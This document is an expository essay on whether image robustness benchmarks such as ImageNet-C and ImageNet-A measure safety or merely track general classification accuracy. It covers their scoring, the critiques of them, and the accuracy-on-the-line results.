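# Do image robustness scores measure safety or general capability?

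## What ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A measure, and why they were called safety research

Image robustness benchmarks measure how accurately an image classifier labels pictures unlike those it was trained on. Two of the best known are ImageNet-C, a set of ordinary photographs that a program has blurred, darkened or otherwise degraded, and ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that a particular classifier misclassified. Both date from 2019, and their makers presented them as work on reliability in settings where mistakes can hurt people. Researchers also included this kind of robustness in lists of open problems in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm. But classifiers that do better on ordinary photographs also tend to do better on the harder ones, so a rising robustness score may reflect little more than general progress in image recognition.

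ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A both build on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that became the standard benchmark for image classification in the 2010s. The usual version has 1,000 classes, such as goldfish and volcano, with about 1.2 million photographs for training and 50,000 "validation" photographs for testing. A classifier gives every class a score for each picture. Its top-1 accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the highest-scoring class is correct, and its top-1 error is the share for which that class is wrong. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, gets 43.5% of the validation pictures wrong. ResNet-50, a deeper network from 2015 that is still a common baseline, gets 23.9% wrong.

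ImageNet's training and test photographs share the same sources and selection procedure, so statisticians treat both sets as draws from one distribution. Accuracy on such a test set is called *standard accuracy*, or in many papers *in-distribution accuracy*. A classifier used in a car or a hospital encounters different conditions, such as fog, a cheap camera, or an object in a strange place. *Distribution shift* is any such difference between the data a model learned from and the data it later receives, and *shifted accuracy* is the share of correct answers on a test set from the different distribution.

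Much of the later argument is about how closely two scores move together across many models. If each model is plotted as a point, with one score on each axis, the Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. A rank correlation, usually Spearman's, applies the same calculation to the models' ranks on the two tests, so it equals 1 whenever both tests put the models in the same order, even if the relation is a curve. R-squared is the share of the variation in one score that a fitted line accounts for. For a straight line and two variables, it is the square of the Pearson correlation, so a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half the variation unexplained.

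### ImageNet-C: the same photographs, damaged

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of algorithmic corruption to the ImageNet validation photographs. Three add noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), like the speckle caused by low light or bit errors. Four add blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four imitate weather and daylight (snow, frost, fog and changed brightness), and four are digital effects (altered contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption has five levels of severity, from barely visible to extreme, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions. The program also varies the corruptions where possible, so no two photographs have the same fog pattern.

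Researchers testing a network on ImageNet-C may train it on ImageNet and on other data of their choosing, but Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the benchmark's 15 corruptions and ask anyone who does so to declare it. Earlier experiments had found that a network tuned on one kind of blur did not become good at handling other kinds, so a network trained on the test corruptions would get a score that overstated how well it handles unforeseen ones. For tuning, the benchmark includes four extra corruptions, among them spatter and speckle noise, that do not count towards the score.

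ImageNet-C measures average performance, and this separates it from the better-known work on gradient-based attacks. In such an attack someone uses the network's own gradients to compute a small change to the input that will cause an error. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the contrast in symbols. For a classifier $f$, pictures $x$ with true labels $y$ from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and a set of corruptions $C$, *corruption robustness* is

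$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right],$$

the accuracy one expects when a corruption comes along at random. Robustness to attack is usually

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big),$$

the accuracy that survives the worst change $\delta$ within a small budget $b$. Nobody is trying to fool the classifier in the first expression. An ImageNet-C score is therefore evidence about bad weather and bad cameras, and only indirectly about adversaries.

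Scoring takes a little care because the corruptions differ in difficulty. AlexNet's average error is 92.3% under impulse noise and only 56.5% under changed brightness, so in a plain average of errors the hard corruptions would swamp the easy ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's error instead. Write $E^f_{s,c}$ for the top-1 error of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is

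$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},$$

and the mean of the 15 corruption errors, written as a percentage, is the *mean corruption error*, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

A low mCE can come about in two ways. A network may lose little when the pictures get worse, or it may start from such a low error on clean pictures that it can afford to lose a lot. To tell these apart, the same paper has another measure, which subtracts each network's error on clean pictures before dividing:

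$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}.$$

The *relative mCE* measures how many percentage points of accuracy a network loses when images are corrupted, compared with how many AlexNet loses, averaged over the 15 corruptions.

The two measures can disagree, as they do on pixelated pictures for ResNet-18, a small member of the ResNet family, and the larger ResNet-50. The errors below are averages over the five severities, calculated from the published scores.

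| Pixelation | AlexNet | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on clean pictures (%) | 43.5 | 30.2 | 23.9 |
| Error on pixelated pictures (%) | 71.8 | 57.4 | 55.3 |
| Corruption error | 100 | 80 | 77 |
| Percentage points lost | 28.3 | 27.2 | 31.4 |
| Relative corruption error | 100 | 97 | 111 |

ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes on pixelated pictures than ResNet-18, so its corruption error improves from 80 to 77. But it starts with higher accuracy on clean pictures and loses more of it when they are pixelated, 31.4 points compared with 27.2. Its relative corruption error therefore worsens from 97 to 111, which is worse than AlexNet's. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, the pattern is the same, though relative error worsens less. mCE falls from 84.7 for ResNet-18 to 76.7 for ResNet-50, while relative mCE rises from 103.9 to 105.0.

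That pattern held for most of the networks that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested, which span the years in which image recognition improved fastest.

| Network | Error on clean pictures (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 117.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8 | 81.6 | 111.1 |
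| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |

Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, the error on clean pictures nearly halved and mCE fell by almost a quarter, but relative mCE stayed about the same or got slightly worse. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that accuracy gains mostly explained the gains in mCE, and that "corruption robustness in itself has barely changed". The correlations across the seven networks in the table are consistent with this. Clean error and mCE have a Pearson correlation of 0.93 (an R-squared of 0.86) and a rank correlation of 0.93. Clean error and relative mCE have a Pearson correlation of −0.14, which is indistinguishable from zero with only seven points.

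A hypothetical network with ResNet-50's error on clean pictures that lost exactly as many points as AlexNet under every corruption would be no better than AlexNet at withstanding damage. Its mCE would still be about 75, slightly better than the real ResNet-50's 76.7. Higher accuracy on clean pictures is therefore enough to produce ResNet-50's whole improvement in mCE over AlexNet.

The same paper also reports substantial exceptions. DenseNet-121, a network whose layers reuse the outputs of earlier layers, has a higher clean error than ResNet-50 (25.6% against 23.9%) but a lower mCE, 73.4, with a relative mCE of 92.8. ResNeXt-50, which splits its computations into parallel groups, has a clean error of 22.9%, only a point below ResNet-50's, but its mCE is 68.2 and its relative mCE is 88.6. The bigger ResNeXt-101 reaches 62.2 and 80.1. So the benchmark can measure something that standard accuracy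 misses. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggested that corruption robustness might be a better gauge of future progress in representation learning than clean error is. Representation learning means extracting useful features from data, so a better gauge of it is also a better gauge of capability.

Relative mCE has the opposite fault, since it can penalize accurate networks. If a corruption is so severe that every network gets every image wrong, AlexNet's error rises by 56.5 points and ResNet-50's by 76.1, because ResNet-50 has a lower error on clean images. ResNet-50's relative corruption error is then 135, although the two networks do equally badly. Some of the corruptions come close to this, since AlexNet's error is near 90% under all three kinds of noise. A flat relative mCE from AlexNet to ResNet may therefore hide a little real improvement, but mCE favors accurate networks on every corruption.

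### ImageNet-A: photographs a classifier got wrong

ImageNet-C consists of synthetically corrupted images, so it can be criticised for not resembling real photographs. ImageNet-A avoids this problem by using unaltered photographs that are hard to classify. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) selected them through *adversarial filtration*, which runs a trained classifier on existing photographs and keeps the ones it misclassifies.

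ImageNet-A uses 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen so that confusing one with another would be an egregious mistake, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle. Confusing a Norwich terrier with a Norfolk terrier would prove little about a classifier's flaws. ImageNet-A also leaves out rare classes, classes that overlap with others, and classes that usually form the backdrop of a picture, such as "valley".

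The researchers then downloaded many candidate photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people post and label wildlife pictures, and from Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten different crops of each photograph and discarded it if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. To prevent a few common misclassifications from dominating the set, they kept at most 15 examples of each, then selected clear pictures of a single class by hand. For dragonflies, the ResNet-50 filter reduced 81,413 downloads to 8,925, the limit on repeated misclassifications reduced those to 1,452, and manual selection left 80. The finished set has 7,500 photographs. The researchers put human accuracy on it at roughly 90%, an estimate from the graduate students who helped build it.

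The filter automatically drives ResNet-50's own score to zero, so that score doesn't measure how good the network is. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 with the same design and training data but different random starting values, and it scored 2.17%. If the original errors had been flukes of one training run, the new network would have classified many of the photographs correctly. It got almost all of them wrong, so the photographs expose weaknesses that networks of this type share.

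Networks of other designs also fail on most ImageNet-A images. Ordinary classifiers score 90% or more on normal ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes, but on ImageNet-A, DenseNet-121 scored about 2%. ResNet-152, a deeper relative of the ResNet-50 used to select the images, scored 6.1%, and a large ResNeXt-101 scored 10.2%. The best result in the paper's 2021 revision was 28.2%, from DeiT-base, a vision transformer (a design that doesn't use the convolutions of earlier networks). AlexNet scored 1.77%, ahead of ResNet-18 at 1.15%, even though AlexNet has nearly twice ResNet-50's error on clean pictures. One plausible reason is that the images were selected because a ResNet misclassified them, which puts similar networks at a disadvantage. Small differences among the lowest scores therefore mean very little.

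ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C also measure different qualities, and "robustness" is a loose word for several abilities that need not improve together. Training a ResNet-50 on a mixture of normal and artistically restyled pictures, so that it depends less on texture, lowers its mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 69.3, a substantial improvement. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues found that this kind of training added only 0.13 percentage points to ImageNet-A accuracy. Training against gradient-based attacks lowered ImageNet-A accuracy from 2.17% to 1.68%.

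To explain why these photographs are hard, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues pointed to tendencies they had noticed in networks while looking through tens of thousands of candidates. Networks rely on colour and texture, apply categories too broadly (labelling a tricycle a bicycle), and associate objects with their usual surroundings, such as shovels with snow and hummingbirds with hummingbird feeders.

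Li, Li and colleagues (2021) think the surroundings account for much more of the difficulty. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, they observed that the objects in ImageNet-A are often small and sit in cluttered or unusual scenes. They inspected heat maps of the regions that drove a ResNeXt-50's answers on 100 of the photographs. In about 70% of the misclassified ones, the decisive region did not touch the object. They then had ten volunteers draw a box around each object and cut away the rest. This raised the ResNet-50's score from 0.00% to 25.17%, and a ResNeXt-101's from 5.85% to 34.80%.

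Cropping removes the background and also enlarges the object when the cut-out is scaled back up. Li and colleagues separated these effects by feeding the cut-outs to ResNet-50 at close to their original size. Accuracy was 16.94%, so about two thirds of the gain came from removing the background and one third from enlarging the object. The volunteers also threw out 127 photographs because they showed objects of several classes or nothing recognisable as the labelled object, such as an "ambulance" picture with no ambulance. These photographs made up 1.7% of the set, too few to explain the low scores.

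In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found an even simpler shortcut. Objects in ImageNet-A tend to be in the middle of the frame. Enlarging every photograph and keeping only the centre raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%, without using any information about where the object was. They concluded that a network could score higher on ImageNet-A by learning to zoom in on the middle, without getting any better at recognising objects in unusual forms.

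A network that calls a stingray a volcano because of the ground around it has a real defect, which could matter outside a laboratory. Failures on small objects are less relevant to practical use. Li and colleagues note that practical vision systems usually locate objects before classifying them, so the classifier seldom has to find a fox that fills a tiny corner of the picture. Clutter also doesn't fully explain the low scores. Li and colleagues assembled a new set of 3,286 photographs from ImageNet-A, trimmed so that the objects were of normal size and ResNet-50 still failed. With most of the background gone, two trained human annotators scored 79.5% and 76.7% on a sample, while the best network scored 49.6% on the whole set. An ImageNet-A score is best read as a mixed measure of how well a network recognises odd-looking objects, ignores distractions and copes with small targets, in proportions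 that nobody has established.

Scores on ImageNet-A later rose. In Taesiri and colleagues' tests, CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures from the internet, scored 71.28%. ViT-B/32, a transformer trained in the ordinary way, scored 9.64%, although its standard ImageNet accuracy was almost the same as CLIP's (75.75% against 75.03%). Standard accuracy therefore did not reflect whatever CLIP gained from its training data. Li and colleagues had already warned that web-scale training sets may share sources with ImageNet-A, whose pictures come from public websites, so part of such a gain could come from training on similar pictures.

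### Why researchers classed this as safety work

The argument that robustness is a safety problem is older than either benchmark. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described five research problems about *accidents*, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and one of the five was robustness to distribution shift. The paper's running example was an office-cleaning robot. If the robot was trained on factory floors, it might use chemicals that are too harsh for an office, or it might encounter a pet for the first time and try to wash it with soap.

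In its section on models facing new data, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is most concerned with systems that fail without any sign of failing. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its wrong answers. A medical classifier with the same flaw could give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody sends the case to a doctor. The paper therefore sets two aims for these models. They should often perform well, and they should detect when they are performing badly, so that they can act cautiously or ask a person for help.

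Accuracy on ImageNet-C or ImageNet-A measures progress on only the first of these aims. A classifier could halve its mCE and still be just as confident in its remaining errors. *Natural Adversarial Examples*, the paper that introduced ImageNet-A, also introduced ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 images from outside the classes a network was trained on, to test whether the network's confidence drops when it should. ResNet-50 did no better than chance on this test. But the headline numbers in league tables are accuracies and error rates.

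By 2021 robustness had moved from being one of five problems to first on the list. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment (giving systems the right goals) and systemic safety (protecting the setting in which they operate). Hendrycks had also co-written both image benchmarks, and the paper cites ImageNet-C as an existing test of robustness and calls for harder ones. It argues that robustness matters because rare events can have large consequences. A stop sign may be tilted, half hidden, printed on a shirt, or held upside down by a traffic officer. Each of these is unusual, but a car that misreads one can kill someone, and the paper notes that even huge quantities of driving data had not solved the problem.

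Others gave similar reasons. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021), a doctoral thesis by one of the creators of ImageNet-A, names self-driving vehicles and medical diagnosis as areas where reliability is essential. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) repeats both examples and describes distribution shift as inherently linked to AI safety. The examples seem reasonable, since a perception system that fails less often in fog is, other things equal, less dangerous.

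Corruption robustness, as mCE measures it, does not obviously fit the same authors' account of what safety research is for. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues wrote that they concentrate on cases where greater capability can be expected to *decrease* safety, or where the problem is likely to get harder in the coming years. Corruption robustness improved from AlexNet to ResNet while the field was pursuing ordinary accuracy and nobody was working on robustness in particular. They partly concede this point in their agenda, where they write that data and parameter count largely shape the performance of many systems. They also say that developers already have incentives to make their systems partly robust, but lack a reason to prepare for extreme events outside past experience. mCE covers fifteen familiar kinds of image damage, which are quite unlike such events.

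Basart defined robustness as the preservation of functionality under changing conditions. On that definition, the natural measure is how much performance a system loses when conditions change, which relative mCE tries to capture. By that measure, there was no progress from AlexNet to ResNet. Someone deciding whether to put a classifier in a vehicle may care more about the total number of mistakes, which fell considerably over the same period. For example, motion blur, which moving cameras often produce, raises AlexNet's error from 43.5% to 78.6% and ResNet-50's from 23.9% to about 61%. ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes on blurred pictures, but its error rises slightly more (37 points against 35), so someone who judged it by its performance on clean pictures would underestimate its error on blurred ones by slightly more. These results leave open whether ResNet-50 is a safer classifier or only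 a more capable one.

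## The near-linear trend between standard and shifted accuracy

Seven networks from one paper are weak evidence of how closely robustness follows accuracy. Better evidence came from researchers who worried that years of competition on the same test photographs had made accuracy scores misleading. Developers compare designs and settings on the public test set, so a network can score higher than others because it happens to suit those pictures. This is called *adaptive overfitting*, and a new test set built the same way should reveal it.

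### Rebuilding two test sets

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tried this first on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes, in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). Accuracy on their new pictures was 4 to 10 percentage points lower, and newer, more accurate models had the smallest drops. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they tested more models and added ImageNet.

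They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new pictures from Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 came from, and two graduate students in the group took the role of the original labellers. For ImageNet, they searched Flickr for photographs uploaded in about the same years as the originals. At least ten paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether each photograph belonged to the named class. The share who said it did is the photograph's *selection frequency*. The new set, ImageNet-V2, has ten photographs for each of the 1,000 classes, sampled to match the selection frequencies of the original validation photographs.

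Every model was less accurate on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. The table shows this for a selection of the about 65 ImageNet models. Its last row is a method that predates deep networks.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | ImageNet-V2 accuracy (%) | Points lost | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
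| PNASNet-large | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-large | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 65.3 | 11.8 | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 | 65 | 65 |

The scores also fell close to a straight line. In percentages, Recht and colleagues fitted

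$$\text{new}=1.69\times\text{original}-72.7\quad\text{(CIFAR-10)},\qquad \text{new}=1.11\times\text{original}-20.2\quad\text{(ImageNet)},$$

with 95% confidence intervals of 1.63 to 1.76 and 1.07 to 1.19 for the two slopes. A slope above 1 means that each point gained on the old test set went with more than a point gained on the new one. Adaptive overfitting predicts the reverse. Later models come out of more rounds of tuning on the old test set, so their gains should shrink on new pictures. Recht and colleagues could not rule out a form of overfitting that costs every model the same number of points, but they thought it likelier that the new pictures were slightly harder.

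To see how much the choice of pictures mattered, they drew two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs. Average accuracy was only 3.2 points below the original on photographs that at least 70% of the workers had chosen, and 2.1 points above the original on the photographs with the highest selection frequencies. All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs, and on all three the models fall close to a straight line, though the curators' choices raised or lowered that line a great deal.

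The size of the accuracy drop on ImageNet-V2 is partly an artefact. Its photographs were matched on selection frequencies estimated from ten or so workers, and because those estimates are noisy, some of the photographs chosen were harder than they appeared. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured the frequencies again and corrected for the bias, which left only about 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop unexplained. The drop is therefore weak evidence that classifiers are brittle. The near-linear trend still holds, because it describes how models compare with one another on ImageNet-V2, regardless of why its pictures are harder.

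### Effective and relative robustness

If standard accuracy predicts shifted accuracy this well, a network that scores high on shifted pictures may just be more accurate overall. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) set out to separate robustness from accuracy. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, which covered ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, the ImageNet-C corruptions, gradient-based attacks, frames from two video collections, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied scenes. Of these models, 78 were *standard*, meaning that their developers had trained them on the ordinary ImageNet training set without specifically trying to make them robust. Most of the others used a technique meant to increase robustness or had extra training data.

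Taori and colleagues fitted each trend line to the standard models alone, so that it would show the shifted accuracy to expect from ordinary progress. The R-squared was 1.00 for ImageNet-V2, 0.95 for ObjectNet and one of the video sets, and 0.83 for the other video set, whose classes match ImageNet's poorly. On ImageNet-V2, almost every model, standard or not, fell within about two percentage points of the line, although standard accuracy ranged from 32% to 88%.

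They illustrated the problem with raw scores by imagining two models. One gets 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and the other gets 90% and 76%. The second has the higher shifted accuracy but loses 14 points where the first loses 5. Their remedy is to compare each model with the trend. If $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy that the trend line predicts for a model with standard accuracy $x$, the *effective robustness* of a model $f$ is

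$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big).$$

A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however high its shifted accuracy.

The line is usually straight only after a change of scale. Accuracy must lie between 0% and 100%, but a sloping straight line can run past those limits. For example, the CIFAR-10 formula above predicts an accuracy below zero for any model that scores under 43% on the original test. Researchers therefore stretch both ends of the axes. On a *probit* scale, they replace each accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. Taori and colleagues used the *logit*, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, which has a very similar shape.

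On a probit line with slope 1 and intercept −0.5, a model with 76% standard accuracy has a probit-scale accuracy of $\Phi^{-1}(0.76)=0.706$. Subtracting 0.5 gives 0.206, and $\Phi(0.206)=0.582$, so the line predicts a shifted accuracy of about 58.2%. If the model scores 62%, its effective robustness is 3.8 points. The same line predicts 40.3% for a model with 60% standard accuracy and 78.3% for one with 90%. The expected loss shrinks from about 20 points to 12 as standard accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, even if all the models lie on the line.

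Relative mCE, the measure that came with ImageNet-C, compares every network with AlexNet, while effective robustness compares a network with the typical score of standard models that have the same accuracy.

A technique can also raise a model's effective robustness while lowering its shifted accuracy. Suppose the model with 76% standard and 62% shifted accuracy was made by applying a technique to a base model on the same line, with 80% standard and 63.4% shifted accuracy. The technique added 3.8 points of effective robustness, but shifted accuracy fell by 1.4 points. Taori and colleagues measure this change as *relative robustness*, which is the model's shifted accuracy with the technique minus its shifted accuracy without it, or −1.4 points here. They count a technique as useful only if both effective and relative robustness are positive.

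In an extreme case, a model can gain effective robustness without any further training. If a ten-class model on this line, with 90% standard and 78.3% shifted accuracy, answers at random half the time, its accuracies fall to 50% and 44.1%. The line predicts 30.9% shifted accuracy for a model with 50% standard accuracy, so the degraded model has an effective robustness of 13.3 points and a relative robustness of −34.1 points.

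Relative robustness is measured against a base model, and the choice of that model is not always obvious. One of the NeurIPS reviewers of *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) asked what the baseline should be when the technique being tested is a new architecture. The ordinary ResNet-50 is the natural baseline for a ResNet-50 with altered training data, but an entirely new design has no equivalent, so only its effective robustness can be measured.

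### Thousands of models on the same lines

The early results came mostly from image networks of similar design and from copies of existing test sets. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues tested how far the pattern extends. For each pair of distributions, they trained many models on data from the first, varying the architecture, training algorithm, random seed and amount of data. They then measured every model's accuracy on held-out data from both distributions, plotted one accuracy against the other on probit axes and fitted a line. Altogether they trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations.

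| Training data | Shifted test | Models | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 (another rebuilt test set) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (same classes, pictures from ImageNet) | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images, 2016 to 2018 | 162 | 0.984 |

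The satellite result is the most relevant to practical use because the shift comes from the passage of time rather than being designed by researchers. Models were scored on their accuracy in the region of the world where they did worst, yet their accuracy on held-out images from the training years still predicted that score almost perfectly. Miller and colleagues also found exceptions to the trend, including tissue slides from different hospitals and some kinds of synthetic noise.

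Miller and colleagues then varied one factor at a time to see what would move a model off the line. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, R-squared stayed at 0.99 when they changed a model's size, its regularisation (a penalty that discourages overfitting) or its optimisation settings. It also stayed at 0.99 when they tested each network after every pass through the training data, so a half-trained network falls on the same line, at lower accuracy. Networks trained on random samples of 1% to 80% of the training set also fell on the line, as did methods that work quite differently from neural networks, such as nearest neighbours and random forests. The results were the same for CINIC-10, fog and satellite images.

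All of these choices move a model *along* the line. Doubling the amount of the same kind of training data raises a classifier's accuracy on ordinary images, and raises its accuracy on shifted images by the amount the line predicts. Taori and colleagues had found the same pattern on ImageNet. Cutting the number of training images per class by factors of up to 32, or the number of classes from 1,000 to 125, lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. Pretraining on different data, however, sometimes moves a model off the line.

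Miller and colleagues conjecture a strong form of this trend. For shifts such as ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, a single formula should predict any model's shifted accuracy from its standard accuracy to within one percentage point, provided the model was trained in the usual way, by minimising average error on the original training set. They present their experiments as evidence for this, not proof. If they are right, anyone who needs a classifier for such a shift should pick the one with the best standard accuracy. Research aimed only at standard accuracy would also raise shifted accuracy, so a rise in shifted accuracy alone would not show progress on robustness in particular.

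The trend is less clear on ImageNet-C. Miller and colleagues report that every corruption gives a straighter trend there than on CIFAR-10-C, but in the scores published by Taori and colleagues, models scatter much more widely around the trend on ImageNet-C than on ImageNet-V2. Standard accuracy accounts for most of the long-run rise in corruption scores. Averaged over all the corruptions Taori and colleagues tested, accuracy climbs from 21.6% for AlexNet to 61.8% for PNASNet-large. But VGG-19 with batch normalisation and the mobile version of NASNet, two standard models with almost identical standard accuracies (74.2% and 74.1%), score 37.9% and 44.8% on corrupted images, a gap of nearly 7 points. Their effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 differs by only half a point.

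### ImageNet-A does not follow one straight line

Taori and colleagues found that the trend for ImageNet-A bends, even after they rescaled the axes. Models with lower standard accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Above ResNet-50, scores rise by at least 8 points for each additional point of standard accuracy. The bend falls at ResNet-50's accuracy because the dataset was filtered against that network. Weaker networks mostly fail on the same images, while somewhat stronger ones classify many of them correctly.

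A single straight line fitted through such a bend would pass above the models near it and below the most accurate ones, so the newest networks would wrongly appear to have effective robustness just because they are accurate. Taori and colleagues avoided this by fitting one line on each side of ResNet-50. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that nobody would know which shape to fit to the next unusual dataset. Another replied that the bend itself was a key insight into adversarial filtration, and that future researchers could be expected to look at their plots before choosing a fit.

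A steep slope also magnifies measurement error. Standard accuracy on ImageNet-A's 200 classes is measured on 10,000 validation photographs, so for a model scoring around 93% it has a margin of error of about half a point. With a slope of 8, that half point becomes 4 points of predicted ImageNet-A accuracy, so small effective-robustness figures on ImageNet-A are unreliable.

The steep climb may also reflect how ImageNet-A was built, since filtering a test against existing models can make it hard mainly for the models of its day. The initial drop in accuracy is far larger on ImageNet-A than on ordinary shifted test sets, but later models close the gap faster. Taori and colleagues point to the same pattern in language research with Swag, a test of common sense that was also filtered against existing models. The best model scored 59% when Swag came out, and two months later a new one, BERT, scored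 86%, level with a human expert.

ImageNet-A also shows that models can keep the same ranking on two tests without their scores following a straight line. Rank correlation is enough to tell whether the same models do better on both tests, but effective robustness requires knowing *how much* better a model should do, so it has to account for the knee.

Much of the wider evidence concerns only how models rank. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a study of what benchmark scores can justify, cites two newer alternatives to ImageNet, LAIONet and ImageNot, on which accuracies changed greatly but the order of the models stayed stable. It also describes a case where the gains of one model over another shrank when experts allowed several correct labels per picture.

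### Models with nearly equal accuracy

The R-squared values above come from pools of models that differ widely in accuracy, which raises R-squared. Suppose that shifted accuracy follows a line of slope 1 with a random scatter of 1 point (one standard deviation). R-squared is then 0.98 in a pool where standard accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 points, but only 0.5 in a pool where it has a standard deviation of 1 point. Developers choosing among the leading models of the day are usually comparing models about as close in accuracy as those in the second pool.

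*Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve methods of self-supervised learning, in which a network first learns from unlabelled pictures and only its final layer learns from labels. All twelve used a ResNet-50 and the ImageNet training photographs, and their standard accuracies ranged from 66.5% to 75.1%. Standard accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on ImageNet-V2, but only about 0.6 with accuracy on artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, on sketches and on ImageNet-A. A correlation of 0.6 leaves almost two thirds of the variation unexplained.

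The seven most accurate methods lie within 2.3 points of each other. Their accuracies, in percent, were as follows.

| Method | Standard | ImageNet-V2 | Renditions | Sketches | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 75.1 | 61.4 | 18.9 | 19.2 | 2.3 |
| SwAV | 75.0 | 61.3 | 18.7 | 19.3 | 2.4 |
| MoCo | 74.4 | 61.1 | 24.4 | 26.1 | 1.8 |
| Barlow Twins | 73.2 | 59.6 | 20.2 | 21.6 | 1.5 |
| VICReg | 73.2 | 59.8 | 20.0 | 21.1 | 1.6 |
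| BYOL | 73.1 | 59.7 | 20.6 | 21.4 | 1.6 |
| OBoW | 72.8 | 59.8 | 18.9 | 19.7 | 3.3 |

Among these seven models, standard accuracy still has a Pearson correlation of 0.97 with accuracy on ImageNet-V2, which closely copies the original test. Its correlations with the last three columns, where the pictures look more different from the originals, all lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Seven models is a small sample, but within this narrow band the trend holds only for ImageNet-V2.

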